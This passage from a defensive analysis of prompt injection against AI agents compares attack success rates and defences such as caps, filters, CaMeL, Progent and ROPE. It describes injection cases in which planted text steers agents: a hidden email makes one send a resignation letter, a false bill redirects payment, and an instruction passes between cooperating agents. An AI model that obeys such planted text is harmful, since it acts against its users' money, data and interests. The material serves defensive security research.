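If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 63.4% chance of at least one success. A cap of ten attempts reduces that to 9.6%. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so the benefit of a cap is usually smaller, but it can still be large. In the Gray Swan tests of Claude Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported, the success rate was 63% with 100 attempts, and a cap of ten would have held it to 33.6%.

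Rate limits don't stop an attacker's first attempt. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent operating a computer, worked 17.8% of the time on the first try, so even a limit of one attempt leaves a serious risk. Rate limits are therefore most useful for agents that already resist most single attempts.

Defenders can also give attackers less information. Several filters in Nasr and colleagues' experiments showed outsiders their confidence scores, which a deployed filter doesn't need to do. The evidence that hiding such details slows an attacker's search is mixed. AutoDojo did worse when given PIGuard's scores, but its success rate on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7% when it was given the specific user requests an injection had worked on and not just the total.

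A refusal can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that reads private notes and has a safeguard against sending them out. An attacker who sees a refused request with its contents can learn what the notes say, but in that example learns nothing from seeing only which tool the safeguard refused. Error messages that outsiders can read should therefore omit the contents of the blocked action, but the defender's own log should keep them.

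Those logs are useful because an agent's blocked attempt to send money to a stranger is a warning sign. Repeated blocks of the same kind linked to one sender or page are a reasonable trigger for an alert. Some alerts will be false alarms, since a strict rule also blocks actions the user wanted.

The strongest argument against caps on attempts is that attackers can avoid them. They can practise on a private copy, where attempts don't count towards the victim's cap. They can also plant one text where many agents will read it, so that each victim sees a single attempt. If 1,000 agents read the text and it works on 1% of them, it hijacks ten on average without exceeding any per-user cap.

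A company that runs agents for many customers is in a better position, because it can combine their alerts. Suppose that a text succeeds with probability p on each reader, that each failure has a probability d of raising an alert, and that the first alert leads the company to block the text everywhere. The average number of victims before that happens is

p / ((1 − p)d).

If 1% of attempts succeed and 1% of failures raise an alert, the attacker gets about one victim before the first alert. If only one failure in a thousand raises an alert, the attacker gets about ten. This calculation assumes that every target receives the same text. A program can write a new version for each target, so the company would have to recognise the attacker's account number or web address instead of the wording.

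### Repairing faster

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses an automated attacker to improve the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. Using this record, the attacker revises the injection, and it repeats the process several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that succeed and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

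In one example, a planted email contained instructions to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI considers its access to the agent's hidden reasoning an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see it.

Other companies describe similar work in less detail. Anthropic tests coding, computer-use and browser agents against adaptive attackers and runs a live bug bounty. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Google has announced autonomous systems that detect and respond to threats in real time.

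Retraining can quickly fix a weakness once a company has found it, as it did for the fake-reasoning attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 and mostly failed on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a browser test without added safeguards, Anthropic cut the attack success rate from 31.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% on Opus 5. But in the same test, the rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. Customers need to test again when they change models, because a more capable model can be far easier to hijack than a smaller one from the same company.

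Nobody has published enough dates to compare repair times with attack times properly. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that users had already demonstrated injections against Atlas, which OpenAI had launched that month. One injection made the agent click a button that secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard. OpenAI announced a security update 60 days later, on 22 December, but in response to a different kind of attack that its own program had found. OpenAI doesn't say how long the fix took after that discovery.

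On the attackers' side, retraining a program for a new model may take about half a day, and Guy's workflow tested 440 injections in two to three hours. New models usually arrive weeks or months apart, though a company can update a filter or a system prompt sooner. A simple model shows what the difference in speed would mean. Suppose that an attacker needs a days to find a working injection after each repair, and the defender then needs r days to repair the agent again. The agent is exposed for

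r / (a + r)

of the time. If a is half a day and r is 30 days, the agent is exposed 98% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one day still leaves it exposed 67% of the time. If the repair also makes the next injection harder to find, so that a rises to 30 days, exposure falls to 3%. A fast repair that blocks only one wording is therefore worth much less than one that forces the attacker to start a new search.

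Ma and colleagues doubt that retraining a detector can achieve this, because an attacker can then run AutoDojo again on the new version. Their objection applies less to training the agent's own model, which has sometimes made models resist a much broader range of attacks. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, hundreds of attempts per scenario achieved almost nothing more than a fixed text did. But training only on closely related attacks may make a model more vulnerable to other kinds, so companies need to train on many varied attacks.

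### Filters and layers

Many organisations place several defences in a row and hope that an attack will fail at one of them. If a filter misses 10% of injections and the model obeys 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 1% of attacks will succeed. The correct calculation is

P(passes and works) = P(passes) × P(works, given that it passes).

The last term can be much higher than 10%. An injection that looks like ordinary data may get past the filter for the same reason that the model follows it, as AutoDojo's false billing notice did. A single text can also have a higher success rate than the test-set average. An attacker who finds one that passes every layer can reuse it, perhaps with close to 100% success.

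Even if the layers were independent, an attacker could search for a text that passes them all. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time would let through 0.1% of attempts, but 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks got through both single and combined guardrails, so adding more detectors did not solve the problem.

The dependence can also favour the defender, as it did when the agent ignored texts that AutoDojo had generated to get past PIGuard. Defenders therefore have to attack the complete system and report the measured result, rather than calculate one from separate tests.

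Anthropic's browser results suggest that combining a model with well-matched safeguards can help. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards, but none succeeded with them in the browser tests of Anthropic's own product that The Decoder reported. Filters are also still useful against crude injections, which made up most of what Google found on public web pages.

Using more filters also produces more false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. In 10,000 documents, it would raise about 100 false alarms for one real attack. Three such filters that make their mistakes on different documents would together raise almost 300. People who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

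Filters that delete text without confirmation do damage that is harder to notice. In Ma and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more often than the static attack did on the same model with no filter. On AgentDyn, the benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed only 1.7% of tasks with the ProtectAI filter, so an organisation that installed it would probably switch it off.

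### Keeping planted text out of the plan

The defences that held up best in AutoDojo's tests don't need to recognise an injection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, develops an idea that Willison published in 2023. It divides the agent's work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
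2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or web page, a second model reads the text and extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The software labels every value with its source and checks the labels against fixed rules before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to that colleague. If the notes contain an instruction to transfer money, the second model may follow it, but it can only return text. The program has no payment step, and the notes cannot add one.

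This is why more attempts don't help the attacker. Against a filter, each new text has some chance of success, so the total chance rises with every attempt. If the plan contains no payment, no text can cause one, however many the attacker tries and however skilled the attacker model is. Ma and colleagues' results fit this reasoning, because AutoDojo did no better than the static attack against CaMeL on most models, and at most 0.2 percentage points better on any of them.

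The protection covers the choice of steps, but planted text can still affect the values those steps use. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent writes to the sender of an email and has to find the address in the email's text. An injection can't change the subject or body of the message, but it could change the address, which comes from untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a similar case, in which the second model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. CaMeL's labels and rules are designed for such cases. A rule might forbid emailing private data to anyone the owner hasn't authorised, and in the private-notes example the rules stopped every leak through the reply, whatever the second model did.

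People have to write those rules correctly, and some attacks can do harm without breaking them. CaMeL's few failures in Ma and colleagues' tests all came from the travel setting, where they reached 5.0% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini. That may be because some travel attacks only try to steer the agent towards a particular hotel, which a false review can do without adding a step or sending data anywhere. If the plan includes a choice that depends on what the agent reads, planted text can also decide which branch the agent takes.

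The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents that all used CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, another sent a summary to a colleague on Slack, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator put the summary, including a planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and planned an extra email to an outsider.

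Across five models, the average attack success rate in the benchmark was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. It fell to zero when the agents had to pass untrusted values through a separate channel that the planning model can't read. Most of the five models resisted these attacks fairly well anyway, so the planning model's inability to read untrusted values is a more persuasive argument for this design than the measured zero.

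Two flaws in CaMeL's existing software matter to anyone who relies on the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues, citing *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that the software sometimes labels a value as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. They also note that CaMeL retries a plan after some failures, and that the pattern of failures can reveal private information. Repeated attempts do help an attacker here. But both flaws are ordinary software errors that programmers can fix permanently, unlike a model's general tendency to follow instructions.

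The larger problem is that agents become less useful. On AssetOpsBench, which tests groups of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models in the test, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the agent read something that showed it needed a step the plan didn't include. The planning model can't reason about content it isn't allowed to see, a limit that *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also identifies. In tests in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also much slower than filters or changes to the prompt.

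Stronger models seem to write better plans, so the drawback of planning in advance may continue to shrink. But no model can plan the steps for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list" before reading the list, because the steps depend on what is on it.

### Restricting tool calls and asking a person

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent discover new steps as it works but controls which tools it may use. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes a policy that allows the agent only to search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack. The agent now needs more tools, so the language model proposes a wider policy.

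Ordinary software uses a logic solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one. A policy that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but someone has to approve one that adds any. If one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to send the email, but the software blocks the call because the current policy doesn't allow it. An injection could also cause the language model to propose that permission, but the solver would detect the addition and the change would need approval.

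On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. They excluded two attacks that steer the choice of hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the information doesn't need an injection. Planted texts that told the language model to allow all tools raised the success rate only slightly, as did an older search program called AgentVigil. AutoDojo did better than AgentVigil against Progent, but no better than the static attack.

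Progent's weak point is its policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy, and that hostile text may lead the update mechanism to relax it. Progent also does not address attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, and it can be too strict for unfamiliar work. On AgentDyn, it cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%.

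ROPE did much better in the same test, completing 43.3% of tasks while AutoDojo succeeded in 2.9% of cases. ROPE blocks a tool call when a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, comes from untrusted content instead of from the user. Several people worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

In principle, asking a person to approve new permissions closes the remaining gap. When Shi and colleagues had a human reviewer check the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. But the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any request to add a malicious address. Their result shows that the dangerous decisions reach the reviewer, but it doesn't show that a busy person would decide correctly.

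A careless reviewer also gives attackers a reason to keep trying. If someone approves 5% of malicious requests, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The false billing notice is harder to catch because the user did ask the agent to pay a bill. A message reading "Pay this bill?" would look correct to anyone who doesn't remember the company's account number.

A confirmation request is more useful if it shows where the important details came from. CaMeL and ROPE already track this, so an agent could tell the user that the account number came from the bill and differs from the one they paid last month. The agent should ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, since people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day are unlikely to read the next one carefully.

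### Requests that leave the decision to the content

An agent is easier to hijack when its user leaves more of the task to be specified by what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand into three groups. In the most precise group, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new postal address for an account. In the middle group, the user names the action but leaves a detail to be found in a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". In the loosest group, the user asks the agent to do whatever some text says. The table shows how often AutoDojo succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

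| Defence | Action and details given | Action given, details in the content | Action left to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

With the ProtectAI filter, the loosest requests were almost 12 times as easy to exploit as the most precise ones. A filter flags text that resembles an instruction, but when the user has told the agent to follow a to-do list, an item added by an attacker looks exactly like the rest.

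The differences are probably real but less certain than they look in the table. The last column comes from only four user tasks. The travel setting, where attacks are hardest, supplies 91 of the 127 cases in the first column and none in the last, so part of the gap comes from the setting. The same pattern appeared within the banking setting and in AgentDyn's GitHub and shopping settings, but not in AgentDyn's everyday tasks, where an undefended GPT-4o-mini was easy to hijack however precisely the user wrote the request. Ma and colleagues think this is because the agent called mostly the same tools for all of those requests and so read similar amounts of planted text.

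OpenAI gives users matching advice, warning against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". It also recommends using the browser agent logged out when the task doesn't need the user's accounts. One objection is that people use agents to avoid spelling out every step, and someone who has to read a bill and type in the account number has already done most of the work of paying it.

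Progent and DRIFT appear to escape this trade-off in the table, but for many of the loosest requests they gave the agent only tools that read information. This kept the attacker from making the agent do anything harmful, but it also kept the agent from doing anything useful for the user. As a compromise, developers could have the agent read the list first, without permission to act, and then show the user the steps it proposes. Once the user approved a specific plan, planted text could not add to it. The user would still have to notice a false item among the real ones.

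### Which measures survive full automation

If programs could find targets and attack them without help, defenders would lose whatever protection they now get from the attacker's limited time. Small businesses that are safe today because they aren't worth an expert's time would be among the first affected. Limiting the number of attempts would also help less, except on systems that outsiders can't copy. Blocking known wordings would help very little, because a program can produce a new one for every victim.

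Adaptive testing would become more valuable, because defenders can run the same attack programs before criminals do, with better access to the target. Retraining would still help somewhat if defenders automated it too. Attackers would still have to pay for computing time, and a resistant model can raise the cost of each successful attack from cents to hundreds of dollars. That would protect ordinary users better than banks, whose accounts would be worth the expense to attackers.

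Limits on what an agent can do would lose less of their effectiveness to automated attacks than other defences would. An assistant with no way to send money can't send any, whether a person or a program wrote the injection and however many attempts came before it. Attackers would use programs to look for errors in the software that enforces the limits, but defenders can search the same code and permanently fix the errors they find. The difficult cases are agents that have to follow instructions in other people's documents and also have the power to do serious harm. None of the tested defences makes such an agent both safe and fully useful, so its owner has to remove some of that power or keep a person in charge of irreversible actions.
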